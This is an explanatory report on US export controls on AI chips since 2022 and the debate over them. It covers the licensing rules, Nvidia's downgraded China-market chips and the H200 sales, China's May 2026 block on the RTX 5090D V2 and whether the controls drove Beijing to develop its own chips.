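# The debate over US chip export controls and the American lead in AI after China's May 2026 ban on an Nvidia chip

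## Which AI chips has the United States kept from China since 2022?

Asia Times reported that Chinese customs began blocking imports of the RTX 5090D V2 on 15 May 2026. The American chip designer Nvidia had weakened this graphics card to comply with US export rules, which had kept its best AI chips out of China since 2022. The ban intensified a dispute over whether those rules had protected the American lead in AI or led Beijing to learn to do without American chips.

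Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a license for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since 2022 BIS has tried to limit China's compute, the computing power available for AI, by controlling exports of chips and the machines that make them. It has changed the limits on chips several times, at first because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under them, and from the summer of 2025 because President Trump decided to let China buy some chips that exceed them.

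### What an AI chip does

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once, mostly the multiplications and additions that make up an AI model, while an ordinary processor works through its instructions a few at a time. Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, because drawing a video game takes the same kind of parallel arithmetic. Nvidia first made graphics chips for PC games. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize what is in a photo. Nvidia then shifted its investment to AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

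Developers use the chips for training and inference. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text or images and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training a large model is a single huge effort, while inference continues for as long as people use the model and increases with the number of users.

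Both jobs require fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the parameters it is using from memory. If those parameters take up 70 gigabytes (GB) and the memory delivers 4,000 GB per second, the chip can read them about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 57 fragments a second, however fast the chip can multiply. When a chip serves many users together, they can share each reading, but memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and chip, remains a common bottleneck. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. HBM is in short supply, which limits how many AI chips anyone can make.

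Training a large model also requires fast links between chips. Thousands of chips share the work and continually exchange partial results, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. US rules have at various times restricted chips by arithmetic speed, link speed and memory bandwidth, and each choice still allowed the sale of a different kind of chip.

Few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The factories depend on a few toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands, which is the only producer of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. American firms dominate the software that engineers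 use to design chips. Because chipmaking relies on American tools and software, an American rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to a Chinese buyer.

### How a US export license works

BIS gets its authority mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives a technical description of each controlled item and the destinations that require a license. If a company wants to sell a chip that fits a description to one of those destinations, it must apply for a license, and BIS reviews the application together with other departments.

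The outcome depends largely on the review policy that BIS has announced for that kind of sale. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a "presumption of denial", they start from refusal, so a license requirement can amount to a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers describe this policy as an effective bar on exports.

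The buyer or the intended use can also trigger the requirement. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and it controls sales for certain uses, such as building a supercomputer in China.

Goods made abroad come under US law in two ways. A foreign product is subject to the controls if it contains more than a minimal share of American content. The second way, which matters more for chips, is the foreign direct product rule. BIS extended it to AI chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and it works as a series of tests:

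- The chip, or a computer containing it, meets the performance description on the control list.
- The item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
- The seller knows that the item is going to China, or into a product bound for China.

An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan easily meets the second test because American tools and design software are used throughout the process. Shipping it to China requires a US license even if it never enters the United States.

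### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The restrictions began on 26 August 2022, when the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell its A100 data center chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia warned that it could lose about $400 million in sales that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

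On 7 October BIS turned the notice into a general rule. The rule measured a chip's computing power by what was later called total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. BIS set the threshold at 4,800, but controlled only chips that also had links to other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Most license applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS expected about 1,600 additional applications a year.

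The same rule also targeted China's own ability to make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses for certain chipmaking machines, and for any controlled American item bound for a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) gives the thresholds: processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or below (smaller numbers mean denser circuits), working memory of 18 nanometers or less, and flash storage of 128 layers or more. License applications for factories owned by Chinese companies faced a presumption of denial, while BIS judged those for factories owned by foreign multinationals case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a license to support advanced chip production in China. How far these measures held back Chinese factories is disputed.

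The chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links between chips and leaving their computing speed nearly unchanged. It soon did so with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links cut to 400 GB per second. Fortune (2023) described them as designed for the Chinese market to circumvent the earlier rules. The chips complied with the letter of those rules. Chinese developers who bought them lost some efficiency in large training runs but kept almost all the speed of each chip.

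The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it dropped link speed as a test, so arithmetic performance alone could bring a chip under control. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without that limit, a designer could have offered small, efficient chips that each stayed below 4,800 TPP and let buyers combine them.

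The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia (2023) also listed the RTX 4090, its top gaming card, among the affected products. BIS had promised to exempt consumer chips but require notification to the government for a few high-end gaming models, so gaming cards and data center chips were treated differently. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that on 23 October, weeks ahead of schedule, officials told Nvidia the rule applied immediately to its data center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 was not among the products restricted early.

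The October 2023 package also required a license for controlled chips delivered anywhere in the world to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. That provision later caused confusion, and on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it still applied. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The Commerce Department began requiring licenses in November 2026 for advanced chips sent to overseas data centers that rent them to Chinese companies, as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported.

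### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15% of the H800's arithmetic performance, which BIS now measured, and a TPP just under 2,400. This made it poor for training. But its memory delivers 4,000 GB per second, more than the H800's and about twice as much as the A100's, which made it good for inference. In the example of the 70 GB model above, an H20 could serve a single user faster than an A100, which the United States had barred since 2022.

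In the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, before Washington acted on the H20, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses worldwide for data center chips and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have had the freest access, most countries would have been in the middle tier, and China would have stayed shut out. Nvidia, the company with the most sales at stake, called the rule "complex and burdensome" in its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. A year later, Nvidia still described the replacement's scope and timing as uncertain.

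On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The earlier test, based on arithmetic speed, had allowed the H20 to be exported. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the order, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

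The new limits also stopped Nvidia from selling the RTX 5090D, the Chinese-market version of its flagship RTX 5090 gaming card, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*. Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090D V2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a narrower memory bus, according to Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2*.

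The H20 ban lasted about three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration assured Nvidia in July that it could resume shipments. In August the administration began granting licenses to certain Chinese customers, and officials expected 15% or more of the revenue in return. Nvidia told its investors that officials never wrote that expectation into a regulation. They had reason for caution, because the 2018 act forbids any fee in connection with an application for an export license.

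### The H200 decision and its conditions

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, the strongest data center chip of its Hopper generation, with 25% of sales going to the US government. Chips from Blackwell, the next generation, remained barred. Unlike the H20, which had been cut down for China, the H200 was a full-strength chip, about six times as powerful by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

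The Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids license fees, so the administration made the payment an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection, the government collects 25% of their value on arrival, and the chips then go on to China. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 under a law that lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security.

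It is doubtful that this tariff would hold up in court, according to an analysis by the Congressional Research Service. The tariff exempts so many domestic uses that it may fall only on chips bound for China, and those chips would probably not enter the country at all if the government did not require the inspection. This makes the tariff look like a charge for permission to export. Defenders can argue that it does encourage domestic production, because it might still hit some chips for domestic use and would spare any that Nvidia made in America. The question may never reach a judge, because the sellers have the clearest interest in challenging the tariff but could lose their licenses if they won.

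BIS published the matching export rule on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions:

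- **Volume.** Total sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its sales for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch and measured in TPP. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send China up to half a million.
- **Supply.** Exports may not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check a sample from every shipment, on American soil, and confirm the specifications.
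- **Routing.** Only exports from the United States qualify. Shipments straight from Taiwan or any other country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned firms outside China.
- **End use.** The chips may not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips over a network, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, Russia and Iran among them.

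The routing condition also lets the United States collect the tariff. The end-use conditions depend heavily on what Chinese buyers report about their own customers, and an American laboratory cannot check those reports.

From February the US government licensed small quantities of H200s for specific Chinese customers. By late April Nvidia had earned nothing under these licenses and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in.

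### The main chips in May 2026

The table shows the chips' status when Chinese customs acted. Performance is given as TPP, calculated from Nvidia's published specifications, and the bandwidth figures are based on the same specifications.

| Chip | Performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Legal status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | US license required since August 2022; within the January 2026 limits |
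| H800 | about 15,800 | about 3,350 | US license required since October 2023; within the limits, but made for China |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | US license required since April 2025; some licenses granted from August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case US review since January 2026; 25% tariff; small quantities licensed |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Above the limits; presumption of denial |
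| RTX 5090D V2 | about 4,750 | about 1,340 | No US license needed; blocked by Chinese customs from 15 May |

The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, but the January rule allows very few H800 exports to China. BIS capped a chip's exports at half of its American sales, and the H800 has almost no American sales because Nvidia designed it for buyers in China. The RTX 5090D V2 has a TPP just under the old threshold of 4,800, almost certainly by design.

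The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists parts of the supply chain that China could still use despite the controls, including older chipmaking technology, some equipment, research ties, open-source technology and computing services from third parties.

### What the government said the controls were for

In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it sought to protect national security by restricting China's "access to advanced computing for its military modernization". It named nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and surveillance of citizens as the uses that concerned it. The rule also restricted chipmaking tools because, BIS wrote, China's ability to produce advanced chips at home would itself be "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

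Within a week, officials described a broader goal. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS connected the controls at a public briefing on 13 October to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies such as advanced chips. Judging whether the controls keep chips from weapons laboratories requires evidence of who gets the chips, while judging whether they preserve a lead requires evidence of how fast both countries are advancing. A year later Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, returned to the narrower goal and spoke of a "clear focus on military applications".

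The Trump administration cited American technological leadership to justify selling China more chips. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and said the conditions on sales would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said in the agency's press release that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the same month, members of Congress were discussing limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found the signals mixed.

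Another argument for the H200 sales was that they would slow China's drive to build its own chips. Tom's Hardware attributed that reasoning to internal discussions in Washington. BIS did not list it among its reasons in the rule.

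## What did China ban in May 2026, and why?

Chinese customs added Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 to a list of banned goods on Friday 15 May 2026, the day President Trump ended a state visit to Beijing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had come with the American delegation. The Financial Times broke the news internationally on 19 May, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* reports that the newspaper relied on a document confirming the listing and two people "with knowledge of the matter".

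Chinese manufacturers told HKEPC, a Hong Kong technology site, that customs had notified them and their logistics companies that the card would get no import permits. The notices gave no explanation and surprised Nvidia. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough, says China*, credits HKEPC with reporting the ban first. HKEPC's account and the Financial Times's support each other, since HKEPC's sources handle the cards and the Financial Times had a document.

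Beijing did not announce the ban. Customs had published no formal notice and no authority had given a reason when The Next Web covered the story in *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*. The ban also did not come up in the published transcript of the foreign ministry's briefing the day after the Financial Times report (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 20, 2026*, 2026). No notice or official reason appears to have followed by early December.

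Colorful, a Chinese maker of graphics cards, denied that China had banned the RTX 5090D V2. It showed a new version of the card at the Computex trade fair in early June and said that it was still making and selling the card, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*. Colorful had a product to promote, and it could have kept building cards from chips already in China even if customs was blocking new imports. Still, the ban rests on unpublished instructions, which customs could apply unevenly or drop without telling anyone.

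### Who used the card

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D V2 in China in August 2025. Colorful's versions started at about $2,880, according to Khan's *Colorful Lists GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 Ahead Of Launch*. The card was officially for gamers and 3D animators, but AI developers also bought it because it was a legal way to get a Blackwell chip when they couldn't get the data center models. These buyers included hobbyists who ran open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on home computers, and companies, which could install the cards in racks for training and inference. Wccftech mentions reports that AI firms were refitting the card with 48 GB of memory, double the original amount.

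Accounts differ on how useful the card was for AI, but it seems more capable than Peddie suggests. Peddie calls it unsuitable for serious AI work because Nvidia had locked its AI performance in firmware and cut its memory to 24 GB. Yet its total processing performance of about 4,750 is only 5% below that of the A100, which Washington has restricted since 2022, and its memory is about two-thirds as fast as the A100's. Its main weakness is memory capacity. A model with 70 GB of parameters needs at least three such cards, which have to exchange data over the computer's ordinary connections. The card therefore suited small models and modest experiments much better than the training of large models. An AI company with a good supply of chips would have had little reason to buy it, but Chinese companies did not have one.

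The ban covered only this model. Gamers could still buy the RTX 5080, the next card down in Nvidia's range. Asia Times cites reports that the full RTX 5090 is 30% to 68% faster than the RTX 5080, and that the RTX 5080 is several times faster than the best Chinese graphics card. It also repeats a claim that a new card from the Chinese firm Lisuan equals Nvidia's RTX 4080. The last two claims cannot both be right, because the RTX 4080 is the RTX 5080's immediate predecessor and not much slower.

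Nvidia lost little money from the ban because the card made up a low single-digit percentage of its quarterly revenue, according to The Next Web. The ban drew attention mainly because Beijing was refusing a product that the United States allowed, and because it had done so before.

### Earlier Chinese blocks

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to stay within US limits, and buyers could also use it for AI. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

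As far as outsiders know, the September order concerned the RTX Pro 6000D, but some headlines at the time described a much wider ban. The Financial Times first reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

Reports differ on how strongly Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Next Web reported that by the spring of 2026, Beijing was instructing its largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, including the H20, on the grounds that chips from Huawei and Cambricon now matched them. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and Cambricon is a smaller Chinese chip designer. Asia Times reported that officials urged companies to put domestic chips first,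 though a large company that depends on the government's goodwill may see little difference between that and an instruction.

In November 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had also told new data centers built with state funds to use only Chinese AI chips. Such a rule doesn't restrict private buyers, but it guarantees domestic chipmakers some customers.

In January 2026, shortly after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Chinese authorities reportedly told customs agents not to let the chip into the country. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*, citing Reuters, calls this a de facto ban. Customs used the same method on the RTX 5090D V2 four months later.

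### The conflicting reports on the H200

Between January and May 2026, officials, executives and reporters gave accounts of H200 sales that seem to contradict one another, partly because a sale involved several steps. Nvidia needed a US license, the customer needed Beijing's permission and then had to place an order it could honor, and customs had to let the chips in. People who said the sales had "approval" often meant only one of these steps.

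In late January, while Huang was visiting China, Beijing reportedly allowed Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to buy about 400,000 H200s between them. HotHardware calculated that the chips would cost $12 billion to $16 billion, at $30,000 to $40,000 each. But the permission came with unspecified conditions, and one source said the companies had not placed orders because the terms were too restrictive. On 24 February David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the US Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

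Three weeks later, on 17 March, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments and was restarting production for the Chinese market. On 22 April Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the Senate that his department had licensed exports but the Chinese government had not allowed the purchases. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that this appeared to conflict with Huang's statement, in a letter reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026). Coons asked how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had shipped by the end of April, according to Senator Coons's office (2026).

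A Bloomberg report from May, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *China will open its market to AI chips from US*, suggests how both men could have been right. A person familiar with the matter said that Nvidia did receive orders, but that the Chinese companies later told Nvidia they could not go through with them. Huang may have been describing permission that existed in March but that Beijing later withdrew, or permission with conditions the buyers could not meet.

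On 14 May, during the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo. None had arrived. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and a source said that changes on the American side had partly triggered this, but did not make clear what had changed.

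The US limit also does not match the number of chips China approved. Three firms limited to 75,000 chips each could import at most 225,000, little more than half of the 400,000 that Beijing had reportedly approved for them in January. Either Washington set its limit later, or Beijing approved more chips than Nvidia could legally deliver.

No H200s had reached Chinese customers by the middle of May. Peters, Lutnick and Reuters' sources all agreed on this, and Nvidia recorded no revenue from such sales. What Beijing had permitted remains uncertain, because the January approval is known only through unnamed sources and Huang's remarks. A week after the summit, Nvidia still did not know whether it could sell the chip in China, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026). The first official confirmation of shipments came at a congressional hearing on 14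 July, Legis1 reported.

### Chips at the summit

Many people had expected a breakthrough in Beijing because Huang was on the trip. The White House had left him off its first list of business leaders. Semafor reported that he and Trump had discussed how the head of the world's largest chip company might attract unwanted scrutiny to the trip, and that staying home would have spared everyone "awkward conversations" about chip sales. After news stories about his absence, Trump asked him to come, and he boarded Air Force One during a stop in Alaska.

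The participants disagreed about whether the two sides had discussed chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026) aired shortly after 8 a.m. Beijing time on 15 May, before the summit had ended. Later that day, Trump first said that the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Huang said that he had not raised the H200 with Chinese officials but that officials from the two countries had talked about it.

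The Chinese government did not clear this up. A reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the leaders had discussed controls on American semiconductors. Guo replied that China had repeatedly made its "principled position" clear (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026).

Most of these statements are consistent if the officials discussed Chinese purchases of the H200 but not the American export rules. Greer treated the two as separate matters, and said that buying the H200 was "a sovereign decision for China", according to ABS News Service's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). The talks settled nothing about chips. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found little sign of progress and attributed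 the H200 deadlock to Chinese restrictions on purchases. None of the officials mentioned the gaming card in these remarks.

### Possible motives

Beijing has given no official explanation, so the accounts of its motives come from American officials, unnamed sources and Chinese commentators. These accounts are mostly about the H200. Some do not apply to the RTX 5090D V2, because the US required no license for that chip and took no share of the revenue.

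Most observers think Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers. Lutnick told the Senate the Chinese government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". Trump said China had turned down the H200 because "they want to develop their own". Greer said Chinese officials sometimes felt that America's lead in AI chips "can stop their own growth". All three belonged to an administration that had approved the sales but could not point to any, so they had an interest in holding Beijing responsible.

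Reuters also wrote that Beijing feared imports would weaken its push for homegrown chips. Huang, who had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the Chinese government, said that it had to decide how much of its local market to protect. Weak demand does not seem to have been the obstacle. Lutnick believed that Chinese cloud companies wanted the H200, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*. China also had an industry to protect. The Fudan commentary puts Chinese companies' share of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025 at more than 41%.

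Protectionism is a weaker explanation for the ban on the gaming card. A Chinese manufacturer told HKEPC that banning the card would do nothing for Chinese AI chips, because Nvidia had already locked its AI performance. If Beijing had wanted to help Chinese makers of gaming cards, it would have made more sense to stop the RTX 5080 as well. The best available explanation is probably that China wanted to end the card's use for AI, though this depends on how many AI developers used it, and nobody has published a figure. A columnist for the Chinese news site Kdnet.net, quoted by Asia Times, compared the ban to cutting off a "back channel" to Blackwell computing power. On that reading, customs did to a consumer card roughly what the internet regulator had done to the RTX Pro 6000D in September.

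Some evidence also suggests that security fears contributed to the ban. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration labeled some American graphics chips a security risk and sought answers about possible backdoors, hidden features that would let someone else spy on a chip or disable it, according to Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Reuters reported that officials in Beijing also worried about tampering with the H200, because the American terms required the chips to pass through the United States before going on to China. One Reuters source also pointed to two recent regulations on supply chain security from the State Council, China's cabinet, which had prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology.

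Concern about dependence explains the May ban better than fear of tampering in transit or general distrust of Nvidia's hardware. A company that builds its AI service on imported cards is exposed to the next American rule whether or not the cards contain a backdoor. Fear of tampering in transit cannot explain the ban, because the gaming card did not have to pass through the United States. General distrust of Nvidia's hardware is hard to reconcile with the continued sale of the RTX 5080, a card of the same Blackwell generation.

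The timing of the ban made some people suspect a bargaining move, but there is no direct evidence that anyone chose the date for its effect, and no report of a Chinese demand attached to the ban. Beijing blocked the Nvidia product while the company's chief executive was in town, and Tom's Hardware suggested that this could be a signal that China did not need weakened American chips. HotHardware had similarly suggested that the January block on the H200 might be leverage. Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States in September, which gave Beijing a reason to want leverage. But the card offered little, because Nvidia earned so little from it. The H200 would have offered much more, with billions of dollars in sales and Trump's own policy at stake.

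Chinese commentary gives more weight to the American terms. The Fudan commentary argues that by accepting the revenue share and the testing in the United States, Beijing would have recognized Washington's authority over supply chain rules and let it keep extracting value from China's computing infrastructure. It accuses American officials of "mistaking effect for cause" when they blame the delay on reluctant Chinese buyers. This view has some support outside China. The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* cites sources who blamed disagreements over the terms in both countries. Lutnick had ruled out negotiating the terms in February, saying Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

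Objections to the terms could explain why the H200 orders stalled after January even though Beijing had reportedly approved them, but not why China blocked the RTX 5090D V2, which came with no such terms. For that card, some in the trade suggested a related motive, wounded pride. The manufacturer quoted by HKEPC thought it highly likely that the government saw the downgraded card as an insult and did not want it on the Chinese market. The manufacturer was guessing, since customs had told it nothing, but American officials had given the idea some basis. In a July 2025 interview quoted in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*, Lutnick said that China did not get Nvidia's best, second-best or third-best chips, only "the fourth one down".

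When Chinese officials spoke about chips in the weeks after the ban, they complained about American rules. On 4 June, He Yongqian, a commerce ministry spokesperson, said that US "abuse of export controls" had seriously undermined the stability of global semiconductor supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The Kdnet columnist connected those rules to the ban, writing that the United States was using export controls to put pressure on China and that China had decided it no longer wanted even the downgraded versions of foreign chips.

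## Did US restrictions teach Beijing to stop buying American chips?

Critics of the export controls often argue that China turned away American chips because Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply at any time. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) makes this argument. It appeared in the online newsletter AI Central on 7 May 2026, eight days before Chinese customs began blocking the RTX 5090D V2, so it responds to the January block on the H200, not the ban on the gaming card. Only the opening is free to read, but it includes the main steps of the argument.

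### The case that American supply was unreliable

After years of tightening US export controls, the Trump administration relaxed some restrictions in December 2025. Members of Congress responded in March 2026 with the Chip Security Act, a bill to put tracking technology into exported chips. According to Jordamøn, Chinese planners concluded that Washington could repeatedly revoke and restore access to American chips, and that no supply chain could keep up with these political changes.

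Beijing therefore paid for replacements. In May 2024 it launched its third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion. Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centers to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. In January 2026 SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, moved to take full control of its Beijing subsidiary for $5.8 billion. Washington cleared the H200 for sale to China that same month, but the offer had lost its value because China had already committed to replacing the chip.

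The dates fit only part of this account. When Beijing launched the fund in May 2024, Washington had only tightened its rules on AI chips. Planners may well have expected more restrictions, but they had not yet seen access return and disappear again. That came in 2025 with the three-month ban on the H20. The US government also imposed controls on chip design software that year and lifted them within a month. Taipei Times (2025) wrote that Beijing saw this as more evidence of how vulnerable China was to sudden moves by Washington.

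*Ball game's over* (Brookings, 2026), published on 17 June, is the fullest later version of the argument. It reasons from Washington's block on the H20 that, if Chinese companies learned to build competitive models on the H200, Chinese officials would have expected Washington to block that chip too. Brookings infers this from events, writing of what the authorities "must have learned". It concludes that American companies have lost the Chinese market for good, a prediction tested by Beijing's purchases later in the year.

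Other critics blame the restrictions themselves more than their unpredictability. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, published a month before the H200 block, argued that the controls had made chips a matter of national pride and set off a wave of Chinese investment. Kumar, an electrical engineer at the University of Illinois, doubted that the United States would win back its market share even if it dropped the controls. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, the controls helped convince policymakers and companies that self-sufficiency "was no longer optional", and Huawei executives have acknowledged American policy's role. Huawei gained more than any other company from the loss of foreign competition, so its executives are well placed to judge, but they also have an interest in telling Washington that controls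 don't work.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how unreliable supply can outweigh better performance. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that an American chip does 100 units of work a year and a Chinese chip 60. If Washington cuts off the American supply, the buyer gets no work done that year and also pays a switching cost equal to 20 units, mostly for rewriting software. With a yearly chance *p* of a cutoff, the American chip is worth on average

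100 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 100 − 120*p*.

The Chinese chip is worth 60 whatever Washington does, so it is the better choice when 100 − 120*p* is below 60, that is, when *p* is above 1/3.

The government may count a benefit that the buyer doesn't. Engineers who use Chinese chips find faults in them and write software for them, and much of the benefit goes to the chipmaker and its later customers. If the government values this learning at 10 units, a Chinese chip is worth 70 to it, and the threshold falls to one in four.

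| Yearly chance of a cutoff | American chip | Chinese chip, to the company | Chinese chip, to the government | Who prefers which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 60 | 70 | Both prefer the American chip |
| 30% | 64 | 60 | 70 | The company prefers the American chip, the government the Chinese one |
| 40% | 52 | 60 | 70 | Both prefer the Chinese chip |

If Chinese companies and Beijing both put the risk at between one in four and one in three, the companies would order H200s and Beijing would refuse to let them in. On the government's side, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, argues that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and weaken the incentive to adapt software to them. Companies may have their own reason to resist Huawei's chips, because Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI, and they would rather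 not depend on a rival.

The threshold for switching depends on how good the Chinese chip is for the job. If it does 80 units of work, the company should switch once the risk exceeds one in six. If it does only 40, the threshold rises to one in two. This may be why Beijing has treated some uses differently from others. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told AI labs to use Chinese chips for inference but were considering allowing H200s for advanced research and development.

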